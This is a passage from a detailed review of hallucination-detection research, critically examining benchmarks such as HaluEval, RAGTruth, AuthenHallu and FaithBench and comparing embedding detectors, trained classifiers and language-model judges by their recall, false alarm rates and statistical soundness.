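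When the scores of 600 known errors are sorted, a new error of the same kind is equally likely to fall into any of the 601 gaps before, between and after them. If the threshold is the 30th lowest score, 30 of those gaps lie below it, so the chance of missing the new error is 30 ÷ 601, or 4.99%.

The strict rule takes the rank (*n* + 1)α and rounds it down. Here that is 601 × 0.05 = 30.05, which gives 30. Sinha rounds up to 31, which raises the chance of a miss to 5.16%, just over the limit. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) also round up, but they count from the top. They would round 601 × 0.95 = 570.95 up to 571, and the 571st score from the top is the 30th from the bottom. Sinha's slip makes almost no practical difference because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and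 with 600 errors the recall from any one set typically differs from that average by about 0.9 percentage points.

The method does not limit false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that its guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, but the result is then useless. A random score can catch 95% of errors only by flagging about 95% of all answers, including sound ones, so a false alarm rate of 95% at this setting is no better than chance.

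### Where the errors came from

Sinha used four datasets whose errors arose in very different ways.

Sinha paired questions from the Natural Questions dataset, each with an answer from a different document. These wrong answers are usually about a different subject, and embeddings are good for detecting that kind of change.

HaluEval's errors are much closer to the right answers. To build *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a relevant passage, and told it to write a plausible false answer at most about five words longer than the right one. In one example from the instructions, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70". ChatGPT wrote two candidates under different styles of instruction, then picked the more plausible. HaluEval also has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies with human labels, but no source passages to test them against.

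The errors in *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) arose naturally as six models from 2023 answered everyday questions from retrieved passages, described businesses from structured data, and summarised news. Two annotators marked the unsupported or contradicted words in each of the 17,790 responses, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. The annotators found hallucinations in 43.1% of the responses, counting details that may be true but are missing from the source. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model wrote that the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32, an error in which every number appears in the source.

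The fourth dataset, WikiBio GPT-3, comes from *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), which used text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, to write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, each from little more than a name. Annotators judged 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate. The model had no source text, so these are errors in what it retained from training, unlike those of a system that misstates a retrieved document.

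| Dataset | Origin of the errors | False alarm rate at the 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, told to write false answers | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models working from sources | 88% |
| WikiBio GPT-3 | GPT-3 writing from memory | 50% |

The RAGTruth false positive rate is the most relevant to a real RAG system, but it is based on only 65 sound answers and has a 95% confidence interval from 77% to 94.5%. If 300 of 1,000 answers were faulty, a detector with these rates would flag 285 of them and 616 of the 700 sound ones. Its precision would be 32%, slightly better than the 30% expected from picking answers at random.

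The WikiBio figure is even weaker evidence. *Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) reports only 12 fully factual passages in the dataset, so a single passage could change the false alarm rate by eight percentage points or more.

### A good average and a bad tail

On HaluEval, the entailment model alone had an AUROC of 0.81, yet it too flagged every sound answer at the 95% target. According to the revised version of the paper, which Sinha posted on 18 December 2025, the average entailment probability was 0.93 for sound answers and 0.42 for errors. Both results were possible because most errors had probabilities near either 0 or 1. To catch 95% of the errors, the detector had to flag every answer below about 0.999, which included all the sound ones.

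AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can stay high even if the detector rates a small group of errors as sounder than any sound answer. It could in principle reach 0.95 even if achieving 95% recall required flagging every sound answer.

The same figures suggest that the entailment model is more useful than the 100% implies. Given the average score for sound answers, a threshold of 0.5 would falsely flag at most 13% of them. If the scores do cluster near 0 and 1, the detector would catch roughly 58% of the errors and falsely flag about 7% of the sound answers. It therefore fails specifically when very high recall is required, which a hospital might need but a casual search tool might not.

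### The judge caught two-thirds of the errors

Sinha also asked GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, to label the answers in 200 HaluEval examples "faithful" or "hallucination". The model falsely flagged 7% of the sound answers (confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%), which Sinha compares with 100% for the embeddings. But it caught only 67% of the hallucinations, far below the 95% that the embedding detector was required to catch.

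In a fairer comparison, Sinha lowered the embedding detector's recall to match the judge's 67%. The detector's false alarm rate was still about 78%, clearly worse than the judge's. It is also worse than chance, because flagging 67% of answers at random would give a false alarm rate of only 67%. Some part of the combined score must have been misleading for many of these answers. The 78% figure also cannot describe the entailment score discussed above, because a detector with 67% recall at a 78% false alarm rate can have an AUROC of at most 0.74.

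The judge's advantage over the entailment model is smaller. With 67% recall and 7% false alarms, the judge's yes-or-no verdicts have an AUROC of 0.80, about the same as the entailment model's 0.81. The revised paper lists an AUROC of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.91 for the judge. Neither fits the original rates, which would give an F1 of about 0.77 if half the examples were faulty. The revised paper also puts the judge's 7% in a column for false alarms at 95% recall. An appendix to the first version gives 11% instead of 7%.

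The prompt may have made the judge's task harder than necessary because it included the document and the answer but not the question. For example, one HaluEval question is about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, and the false answer is "Labour Party". Without the question, a judge can hardly determine whether those two words are faithful to the document.

Cost is one of Sinha's main arguments for considering embeddings, but the paper's two versions give different prices for GPT-4o-mini. The price is about $0.10 per 1,000 checks in the first version and $15 in the revision, which is 150 times as much. At the lower price, there would be little reason to accept a much worse detector to save money.

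Judges had mixed results in other tests. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* compared six sets of detection metrics on text from 37 language models and found that GPT-4, a 2023 model, performed best overall as a judge. Niu and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, also from 2023, on RAGTruth, and its results were almost the opposite of those from Sinha's judge. It caught 97.9% of the faulty responses, but its precision was 46.9%, so more than half of the responses it flagged were not faulty.

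Nobody appears to have rerun Sinha's judge test with a 2026 model. The closest recent evidence is *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (November 2026), which tested 14 models on a different set of hallucinations. Most were between 50% and 70% accurate. Newer judges may still do much better on HaluEval, where they have a passage to check against, but being newer doesn't guarantee it.

### Do better models hide their errors better?

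Sinha blames the embeddings' failure on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. People tend to prefer fluent, confident answers, and Sinha argues that this training therefore yields errors that sound right and stay close in meaning to the source.

The four datasets cannot properly test Sinha's explanation. The swapped answers in Natural Questions are not model errors, so the jump from 0% to 100% is not evidence about the effect of model training. Sinha treats the GPT-3 model behind WikiBio as older than RLHF, but Li, Cheng and colleagues list text-davinci-003 as an InstructGPT model, a family that OpenAI trained with human feedback. RAGTruth offers a better comparison because its six models did the same tasks. If Sinha were right, the stronger models' errors should be harder to detect, but the false alarm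 rates show no such pattern. Sinha reasonably takes this as a sign that the problem affects all models, but it also counts against the proposed cause.

There is some evidence for Sinha's view. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* that the larger a language model was, the harder its remaining hallucinations were to detect. But they studied model size, and RLHF could have a different effect.

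Marín's experiment separates the two ideas more directly by comparing a person's errors with a model's. A person with no expertise answered 212 questions from memory, inventing what they didn't know, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, wrote false answers to the same questions on request. Marín measured how often the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across four encoders, the rate was 69–78% for the person's errors and 73–76% for Claude's. Claude's false answers were closer to the correct ones, with an average similarity of 0.86–0.96 against 0.72–0.92 for the person's, but the person's were just as hard to detect, so the problem can arise without RLHF.

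The detection rate depended more on the subject than on the writer. It was 57% in fields such as programming, where answers follow a fixed template and only a few words state facts, and 88% in fields where wrong explanations tend to use vocabulary from a neighbouring topic. One English speaker wrote all the human errors, so these rates may not apply to other people's errors.

### HaluEval is not a sample of real errors

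Sinha's main result uses HaluEval, which Sinha describes as a set of real hallucinations. However, ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers in HaluEval. Niu and colleagues had already warned that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones.

Marín's results make the choice look worse. On HaluEval, plain cosine similarity between question and answer reached an AUROC of 0.941, and the correct answer was closer to the question than the false one in 88–97% of pairs. Sinha compared answers with documents instead of questions, so both results could be right. But Marín's figures need checking, because for two of the four encoders, the average similarity between HaluEval's correct and false answers was only about 0.1, surprisingly low for pairs like "U.S. Highway 60" and "U.S. Highway 70".

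High scores on HaluEval don't carry over to subtler errors. On TruthfulQA, Marín measured an AUROC of 0.365 for cosine similarity, which means that common misconceptions tended to score as more similar to the question than true answers did. The entailment model scored even lower, at 0.311.

*RAGognizer* (2026) found a similar gap with detectors that check for support or consistency. MiniCheck-7B, a model trained for fact-checking, had an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval's questions but 0.63 on RAGTruth's. A version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an entailment model to compare several sampled answers scored 0.83 and 0.61. HaluEval's errors, which ChatGPT wrote on request, were easier for these detectors. A trained classifier can separate HaluEval's true and false answers almost perfectly. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of detection benchmarks, argues more generally that how a benchmark obtains its errors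 limits what its scores can show.

Sinha's other evidence is also limited, because it comes from a single author, several samples are small, and some of the rival methods are approximations of the originals. The advice not to rely on cosine similarity alone is still sound, because the natural errors in RAGTruth and Marín's human errors both support it. The exact false alarm rate for a working RAG system is unknown, and so is the recall if the threshold comes from the wrong data. The conformal guarantee applies only when new errors resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so a company that set its threshold on HaluEval could not be sure of catching 95% of its own system's errors.

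## Three error categories in real chat conversations

Ren and colleagues built the test set AuthenHallu from conversations that people had with chatbots in 2023, because they wanted errors that models had made without being told to, unlike those in HaluEval. They call every fault a hallucination, including user-intent mismatches. The judges they tested see the user's question and the model's answer, but have no source text or reference answer to check against.

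### From a million conversations to 400

The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million chats with 25 language models from April to August 2023. Ren and colleagues kept only English conversations with exactly two questions and two answers. They dropped duplicates, chats with redacted names or empty messages, chats that OpenAI's moderation tool had marked as unsafe, and chats with a question shorter than 3 words or longer than 156, which left about 48,000 conversations.

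To choose among these, Ren and colleagues computed an embedding for each opening question and sorted the embeddings into 45 clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. GPT-4o named each cluster from its 25 most characteristic words. The researchers then removed the clusters about writing stories or code, because errors in such output are hard to judge objectively. That left about 25,600 conversations in 24 clusters, and they sampled the final 400 from these clusters in proportion to their size.

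The sample consists of the conversations closest to the centre of each cluster, not a random selection. These contain typical questions, so the fault rate of 31.4% may not hold for unusual ones. The models are also old and mostly small. Nearly half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, and only five are with GPT-4.

Three annotators with computer science backgrounds independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. One annotator labelled the other 200 alone.

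Fault rates ranged from 60%, for mathematics and for questions about dates and times, to zero in six clusters, including jokes and greetings. Ren and colleagues attribute the errors about dates to weak reasoning about time. But the cluster's keywords include "today", "current" and "2023", so some users were probably asking for the date, which neither a model without a clock nor a judge reading the chat two years later can determine.

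### Three categories with blurred borders

Of the 800 answers, 251 were faulty. The annotators put each of these into one of the three categories from *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*:

- Fact-conflicting (157 answers): A user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that an object gains when lifted 100 metres. The model answered no, but without air resistance the two energies are equal.
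- Input-conflicting (85 answers): To give an invented example, a user asks how to bake sourdough bread, and the model explains what sourdough is.
- Context-conflicting (9 answers): A bat and a ball cost $1.20 together, and the ball costs $0.20 more than the bat. The model sets up the correct equation for the price of the bat, then continues with lines that contradict it. The right answer is $0.50.

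The categories overlap easily in the real examples. In the answer about falling objects, the model gives the same formula for both energies and then concludes that they differ, so it contradicts itself as well as physics. The faulty algebra in the other answer is also mathematically false. Ren and colleagues report how well the annotators agreed on whether an answer was faulty, but not how well they agreed on the category of error.

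The input-conflicting category can also include answers that most people would welcome. In the published example, a user asks how to make a drug and the model only describes the drug, which counts as an error because it doesn't answer the question.

### Six judges without the facts

Ren and colleagues tested six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. The prompt defined a hallucination as content that conflicts with the input, the model's own context or known facts. It allowed only the replies "Hallucination" and "No Hallucination". The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

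| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 0.633 | 0.645 | 0.639 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 0.539 | 0.721 | 0.617 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 0.539 | 0.498 | 0.518 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.544 | 0.490 | 0.516 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 0.569 | 0.458 | 0.508 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B (2024) | 0.620 | 0.279 | 0.385 | 0.08 |
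| Flagging every answer | 0.314 | 1.000 | 0.478 | 1.00 |

Qwen3 had the best F1, but it missed 89 of the 251 faulty answers and flagged 94 sound ones. Gemma missed fewer faulty answers but flagged 155 sound ones.

A program that flags everything would reach an F1 of 0.478, as the last row shows, so an F1 of about 0.5 means little here. Mistral's F1 is even lower, although 62% of its flags are correct, twice the rate of random flagging. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure, but Mistral still ranks last on it, with 0.60. Qwen3 leads on this measure too, with 0.74, followed by Gemma with 0.72 and the other three with about 0.65. Size alone didn't decide the result, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8-billion one.

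### Why more votes and more context did not help

Ren and colleagues also combined the judges by majority vote. The best group (Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1) scored an F1 of 0.627, slightly below Qwen3 alone. A group of five scored 0.589.

Voting helps when judges make different mistakes. If the three judges in the best group had erred independently, their majority would have caught about 68% of the errors with a false alarm rate of about 12%, for an F1 of 0.70. They actually caught 66%, with a false alarm rate of 20%. They lost little recall, so the main problem was that they tended to flag the same good answers. Ren and colleagues also conclude that the judges' errors are correlated. Some of these shared false alarms may be real errors that the annotators missed.

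In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models, which choose from a fixed list of verdicts and give each one a probability. For each of five error types, they had the three best models vote. Voting improved balanced accuracy by about one percentage point over the best single model on two types of factual error, but did worse than that model on unsupported content, self-contradictions and failures to follow instructions.

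A cascade worked better. The strongest model decides alone unless its confidence is low, and then the answer goes to the next model. This gained 1.9 to 3.3 points on factual errors and unsupported content, but at most 0.7 on the other two types. Weaker judges are thus more useful as a second opinion than as equal voters, but only where they can correct the strongest judge's mistakes.

In another test, Ren and colleagues showed the judges the first question and answer when asking them to judge the second. This should help with a follow-up question that makes no sense alone, or with an answer that contradicts an earlier one. But F1 fell for five of the six judges and rose only for Qwen3, from 0.639 to 0.643. Qwen3 raised 24 fewer false alarms but missed 10 more errors. Llama 3.1 caught 31 more errors but raised 133 more false alarms.

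Ren and colleagues suggest that the extra text confused the models. For instance, a small judge may detect an error in the first answer and attribute it to the second. The extra text also could not have helped much, because only nine errors were context-conflicting, and some of those, like the bat-and-ball answer, lie within a single reply.

### Sorting errors is a different skill

For the sorting test, Ren and colleagues told the judges that an answer was faulty and asked which of the three categories it belonged to. The table gives the F1 for each category and the average weighted by the number of cases.

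| Judge | Fact-conflicting | Input-conflicting | Context-conflicting | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Gemma scored highest, at 0.699. Qwen3, the best detector, came fifth. Its scores imply that it labeled 174 of the 251 errors as input-conflicting, about twice the true number of input-conflicting errors. The prompt may have encouraged this by describing the category as "the model does not answer the question", which could also apply to a wrong answer.

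Four of the six judges did much better on fact-conflicting errors than on input-conflicting ones, where the answer doesn't match the request, and Ren and colleagues conclude that models recognise factual errors more easily. However, fact-conflicting errors are far more common, which raises their F1. A judge that always chose "fact-conflicting" would score 0.77 on that category, and one that always chose "input-conflicting" would score 0.51 on the other. Only Gemma beat both scores, and it did so by more on input-conflicting errors (0.10) than on fact-conflicting ones (0.02). The test gives only weak evidence that input-conflicting errors are harder to recognise. It also can't show whether judges overlook them more often, because the judges had been told that every answer was faulty.

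The context-conflicting scores support no conclusion because there are only nine cases, so one more correct answer raises recall by 11 percentage points. Qwen3's 0.22, the highest score, comes from four correct answers, and Gemma's zero could be bad luck.

Self-contradictions seem hard to detect, even for a recent model. Liu and colleagues used a larger sample of them to test GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose 2026 model from OpenAI. They gave it 449 documents with planted contradictions, and it missed 31% of them. It also missed 63% of 89 reasoning chains that annotators had marked as contradictory, although that label included some merely incoherent reasoning.

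Voting and context did not improve sorting either. The best voting group reached a weighted F1 of 0.65, and Gemma's score fell to 0.65 when it also saw the earlier turn. One of the three groups has the same four scores as Llama 3.1, one of its members. This may be a copying error.

### How good is a score of 0.64?

Qwen3's F1 of 0.64 looks better when compared with how well the annotators agreed with each other. On the 200 conversations that all three labelled, the average F1 between two annotators was 0.738, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.591. Qwen3's kappa against the final labels works out to 0.47, about four-fifths of the annotators' figure. Some of its 183 disagreements with the labels are probably cases where people could disagree about what counts as a fault, rather than clear mistakes.

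The human F1 compares annotators with each other, though, so it isn't an upper limit on the judge's score, which is measured against the final labels. An annotator would probably score higher than 0.738 against those labels because annotators helped to set them.

A judge may be less reliable than a small gap in F1 between it and a person suggests. It may miss plain errors that every annotator would catch, while two annotators may disagree mainly about borderline answers. Ren and colleagues do not report the judges' recall on answers that all three annotators marked as faulty, which would settle this. The difference matters when deciding whether to trust a judge with medical or legal answers, where missing an obvious error would be much worse than disagreeing about a borderline one.

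### When the judge has the facts

A judge without a reference has to supply the right answer itself. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested a much easier arrangement. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, asked roughly 30 models for a biography of him and marked every false statement. Five judges then received each biography, along with a list of all the false statements found in any of the biographies, and had to identify which ones that biography contained.

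| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The judge's task is to match a biography against a list of known errors. It can catch the wrong birth year for Monperrus, 1978, because that year is on the list, even if it doesn't know he was born in 1981. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the biography itself, it made four errors, including an invented research post at McGill University. With the list, it seems to have found 77 of 88 known errors and raised only one false alarm.

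The F1 of 0.93 is therefore weak evidence of how well Gemini would detect a new error, and Monperrus acknowledges that the method cannot find errors missing from the list. The comparison between judges is also imperfect, because they apparently weren't all given the same test: the published rates fit a total of 88 known errors for the three newer judges but 100 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o-mini's result also shows that some judges can't use the list effectively.

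Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, gave judges reference answers instead. They collected 900 answers that three small models gave to questions from three datasets, and people labelled whether each answer was factually correct. Two annotators both labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with a kappa of 0.808. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.62 to 0.78, depending on which model had written the answers, and Claude Opus 4.7's ranged from 0.71 to 0.76.

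Qwen2.5 7B appears in both studies. Its kappa was 0.43 to 0.61 when it was given reference answers, while its AuthenHallu results correspond to a kappa of 0.31. The two studies used different questions, so the reference answers may not explain the whole gain. Human annotators in the study with reference answers also agreed with each other more than those who labelled AuthenHallu, which suggests that short questions with known answers are easier to judge.

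A reference can also make a judge less accurate if the prompt is unclear about how to use it. When told to check whether answers were faithful to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 sound answers from Mistral 7B. Many sound answers contain true details that a short reference leaves out, and GPT-5.4 treated these as errors. Under the factual-correctness prompt, it flagged 40 of the sound answers. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa on the same answers hardly changed, at 0.69 under one prompt and 0.71 under the other.

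Outside a test, a judge usually has to find the facts itself. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge built on GPT-5-mini that searches the web, opens the sources an answer cites and reads them in full, including PDFs. On about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, the judge agreed with people 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim, while two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. An older method that reads only search-result snippets agreed with people 81.8% of the time. The two methods differ by only about seven verdicts, but it makes sense that a snippet would often leave out the relevant passage.

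### Stronger judges from 2026

AuthenHallu appears to have no published rerun with the leading 2026 models, but *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* more recently tested three of the AuthenHallu judges alongside newer models. The task was to detect factual errors planted in half of a set of English texts, and an answer of "uncertain" earned half a point. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55%, Llama 3.3 70B 64%, GPT-5.4 71% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85%. On a Chinese version, Qwen3 32B scored 60% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Across all 14 models, the English scores correlated strongly (0.95) with accuracy on naturally occurring errors, so Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably beat the Llama judges on AuthenHallu too.

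Web search also improved the results of five Qwen3 judges, generally by more than letting them reason before answering. Weaker models gained the most from search, but even with it they could do worse than the best models did without it.

GPT-6 Sol's results in the study by Liu and colleagues are less encouraging. On ChatGPT and Llama answers in which people had marked the errors, it missed 17% of the answers that contradicted known facts and wrongly flagged 48% of the sound ones. For invented or unverifiable claims, it missed 41% of the answers containing them and wrongly flagged 22% of the sound ones. Its balanced accuracy on these two categories was 0.67 and 0.68, compared with 0.80 and 0.93 on a second dataset in which GPT-4o had inserted the errors. The first two scores are below Qwen3's 0.74 on AuthenHallu, but the answers and labels differ too much to rank the two models. GPT-6 Sol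 was better at detecting real answers that broke the user's instructions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.79.

GPT-6 Sol was also overconfident. Across the five error types, it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and these included 69% of its mistakes. A person who rechecked only the less confident verdicts would therefore find less than a third of the mistakes.

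## Summaries on which the detectors disagree

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 detectors on a set of difficult article summaries. It counted as a hallucination anything that the article contradicts or does not support, even if it is true. The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 62.3%, where chance is 50%. Checking a summary should be easier than the AuthenHallu test, because the detector can read the article, whereas the AuthenHallu judges had to rely on their own knowledge.

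### Choosing the hard cases

The summaries came from a public leaderboard on which the software company Vectara ranks language models by how often they hallucinate. Ten models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had summarised the same articles. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on the summaries: two classifiers from Google (True-NLI and TrueTeacher), Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as judges. They kept only the articles for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed garbled passages and sports reports that the annotators could not follow, which left 75 articles and 750 summaries.

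Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect words in each summary. They had four labels to choose from:

- Unwanted: The article contradicts the statement, or the statement has no basis in either the article or general knowledge. For example, "I ate the pizza" becomes "I tossed away the pizza".
- Benign: The statement goes beyond the article, but general knowledge supports it. "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden", although the article never gives his first name.
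- Questionable: People may reasonably disagree. A train that was 2 hours and 45 minutes late becomes "almost 3 hours" late.
- Consistent: The article supports everything.

Two or three people labelled each summary, first alone and then after discussing their differences. After discussion, their agreement on "unwanted" versus "consistent" was 0.749 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Agreement fell to between 0.58 and 0.68 when the two middle labels were included. Before discussion, it was sometimes as low as zero.

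Testing detectors only on summaries they disagree about lowers their scores automatically, because at least one detector is wrong about every summary. When there are two detectors, exactly one is right each time. If one catches 70% of the faulty summaries, the other catches the remaining 30%. Likewise, each correctly passes only the sound summaries that the other wrongly flags. Their balanced accuracies therefore average exactly 50%, however well both do on ordinary text. Five detectors can have a higher average accuracy on the summaries they dispute, but it cannot exceed 80%.

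In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) measured a balanced accuracy of 52.6% for HHEM-2.1-Open on FaithBench, compared with 76.6% on an older set of summaries. The way FaithBench's summaries were selected probably explains part of that drop. But AlignScore, which was not used to select them, also fell, from 72.7% to 50.3%, so the summaries seem to be hard for other detectors too. Bao and colleagues warn that neither the scores nor the rankings carry over to ordinary summaries.

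### Detectors trained for the job

HHEM, AlignScore and MiniCheck are classifiers that score how well an article supports a statement. They cost much less to run than a large judge. The three differ mainly in where their training examples came from.

According to Kolena's documentation page *Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) Score*, the first version of HHEM was an entailment model further trained on summarisation datasets. Vectara built the later HHEM-2.1-Open from T5, a Google model trained mostly on short texts. Tamber and colleagues disclose that HHEM-2.1-Open's training data included part of RAGTruth, but they keep other details confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the data resemble a given test.

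AlignScore's developers instead pooled existing datasets, for a total of 4.7 million examples from seven established language tasks, according to *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The large version of AlignScore has 355 million parameters, about three times as many as HHEM-2.1-Open.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, argued that existing entailment data were too simple, because checking a model's sentence often means combining several facts from different parts of a document. They used GPT-4 to make harder examples:

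1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into atomic facts, which are small statements that one can check separately.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "Ana is older than Ben", to take an invented example, they could be "Ana was born in 1960" and "Ben was born in 1970".
3. GPT-4 writes a passage containing all these sentences, which gives an example of a supported claim.
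4. GPT-4 writes the passage again without one of the sentences. If Ben's birth year is missing, the passage no longer supports the claim. GPT-4 checks that the remaining information does not support the fact in some other way.

A second method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, the researchers delete the section's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts the remaining text still supports. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Because GPT-4 supplied or checked many of the labels, some of its mistakes may have passed into MiniCheck.

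### The whole summary or one claim at a time

A detector that scores a long summary all at once can easily miss a single wrong word. The alternative is to have a language model split the summary into claims and then check each one. One unsupported claim is usually enough to make the whole summary faulty.

Splitting a summary into claims makes small errors easier to catch but gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound claims, and these mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of sound summaries that contain ten claims.

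On FaithBench, HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy rose from 52.6% when it read whole summaries to 66.7% when it checked each claim separately. We can estimate from these figures and the published macro-F1 scores that the share of faulty summaries it caught rose from about 8% to about 60%, while its false alarm rate rose from about 2% to about 27%.

Splitting summaries improved the FaithBench results of all seven trained detectors that Tamber and colleagues tested, but it improved average results across four datasets for only four of them. On meeting summaries, it lowered HHEM's balanced accuracy from 69.4% to 60.9%. Splitting helps most when a detector otherwise misses nearly all hallucinations, as several did on FaithBench.

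Two of the three best detectors in the original FaithBench test, RAGAS and TruLens, also split summaries and use GPT-4o to check them. They scored 62.3% and 61.1% on whole summaries, which shows some ability to identify bad ones. But when Bao and colleagues tested whether they could identify the faulty sentences, both scored only 50%, which shows no ability to locate errors. This was partly because the scoring counted sentences that a tool never checked as passed. Even so, an editor could not rely on either tool to find the sentence that needs correcting.

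Tang and colleagues concluded that splitting is unnecessary, and Si and colleagues later found that it hardly mattered. Splitting changed MiniCheck's average macro-F1 on 12 tasks from 80.7% to 80.8%, and changed the average for GPT-5.2, a 2025 model, from 86.1% to 85.9%. These results are compatible with the large changes on FaithBench because both teams mostly tested single sentences or claims, which leave little to split.

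### Four datasets and three prompts

Tamber and colleagues compared trained detectors and judges on FaithBench and three other sets of summaries. AggreFact's summaries come from models that predate ChatGPT, and TofuEval's cover particular topics from meetings. They used only the news summaries from RAGTruth, and only the FaithBench summaries that most annotators had labelled unwanted or consistent. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

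| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Luo prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o, FACTS prompt | 81.6 | 82.6 | 76.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini-high, Luo prompt | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 76.2 |
| o3-mini-high, FACTS prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 75.0 |
| MiniCheck 7B, whole summary | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 | 73.5 |
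| MiniCheck 7B, by claim | 74.3 | 73.3 | 76.9 | 60.1 | 71.2 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, whole summary | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 | 65.8 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open, by claim | 73.2 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 66.7 | 67.1 |
| AlignScore-large, whole summary | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| AlignScore-large, by claim | 73.9 | 67.9 | 56.1 | 62.8 | 65.2 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had the best average, at 77.4%. On FaithBench, o3-mini-high did best, with 68.8%. It is OpenAI's early-2025 reasoning model o3-mini set to its highest effort. That score and its macro-F1 imply that it caught only about 44% of the unwanted hallucinations, with a false alarm rate of about 6%. MiniCheck 7B, a later and larger version of the original MiniCheck, came within four points of GPT-4o on average, although it is small enough that a company can run it in-house.

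The FACTS prompt comes from a Google benchmark, and the Luo prompt from a 2023 study by Luo, Xie and Ananiadou. Switching from the FACTS prompt to the Luo prompt lowered o3-mini-high's score on FaithBench by 5.5 points but raised its average by 1.2 points. Qwen2.5 72B's average rose more, from 67.4% to 75.3%. That gain is about twice GPT-4o's lead over MiniCheck, so a comparison that uses only one prompt can easily rank two judges in the wrong order.

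Bao and colleagues found the reverse on FaithBench, where GPT-4o scored 56.2% with the Luo prompt and 52.2% with the FACTS prompt. They suggest that the FACTS prompt caused errors by making judges reason step by step. But they describe the Luo prompt as the simple one, whereas Tamber and colleagues say it asks for reasoning, so the two teams may have used different versions. The teams also treated borderline summaries differently. GPT-4o with the Luo prompt also helped select the FaithBench articles, which could have lowered its score with that prompt. We therefore can't tell from these results whether reasoning helps a judge.

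### Nine annotated summaries as a guide

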